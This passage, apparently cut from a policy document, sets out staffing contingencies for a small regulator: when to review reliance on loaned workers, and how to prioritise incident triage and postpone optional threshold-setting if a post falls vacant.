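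- One of the five permanent posts falls vacant. Another permanent official should take over its decisions, and if none of them understands the subject, those decisions should wait.
- More than two of the eight loans need an extension because of late recruitment. The body should then find out whether its pay or its hiring process is at fault before it borrows anyone else.

The limits of three workers and two extensions are judgements, and a larger body could set them differently.

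A regulator has to keep receiving incident reports even when a post is empty, so if it stops the plan, it has to give up optional work first. It keeps the three triage posts and continues any urgent investigation. It postpones new thresholds unless the statute sets a date for them. In that case, it can publish a temporary threshold that expires after, say, 18 months, and its permanent staff will have to decide whether to keep it.
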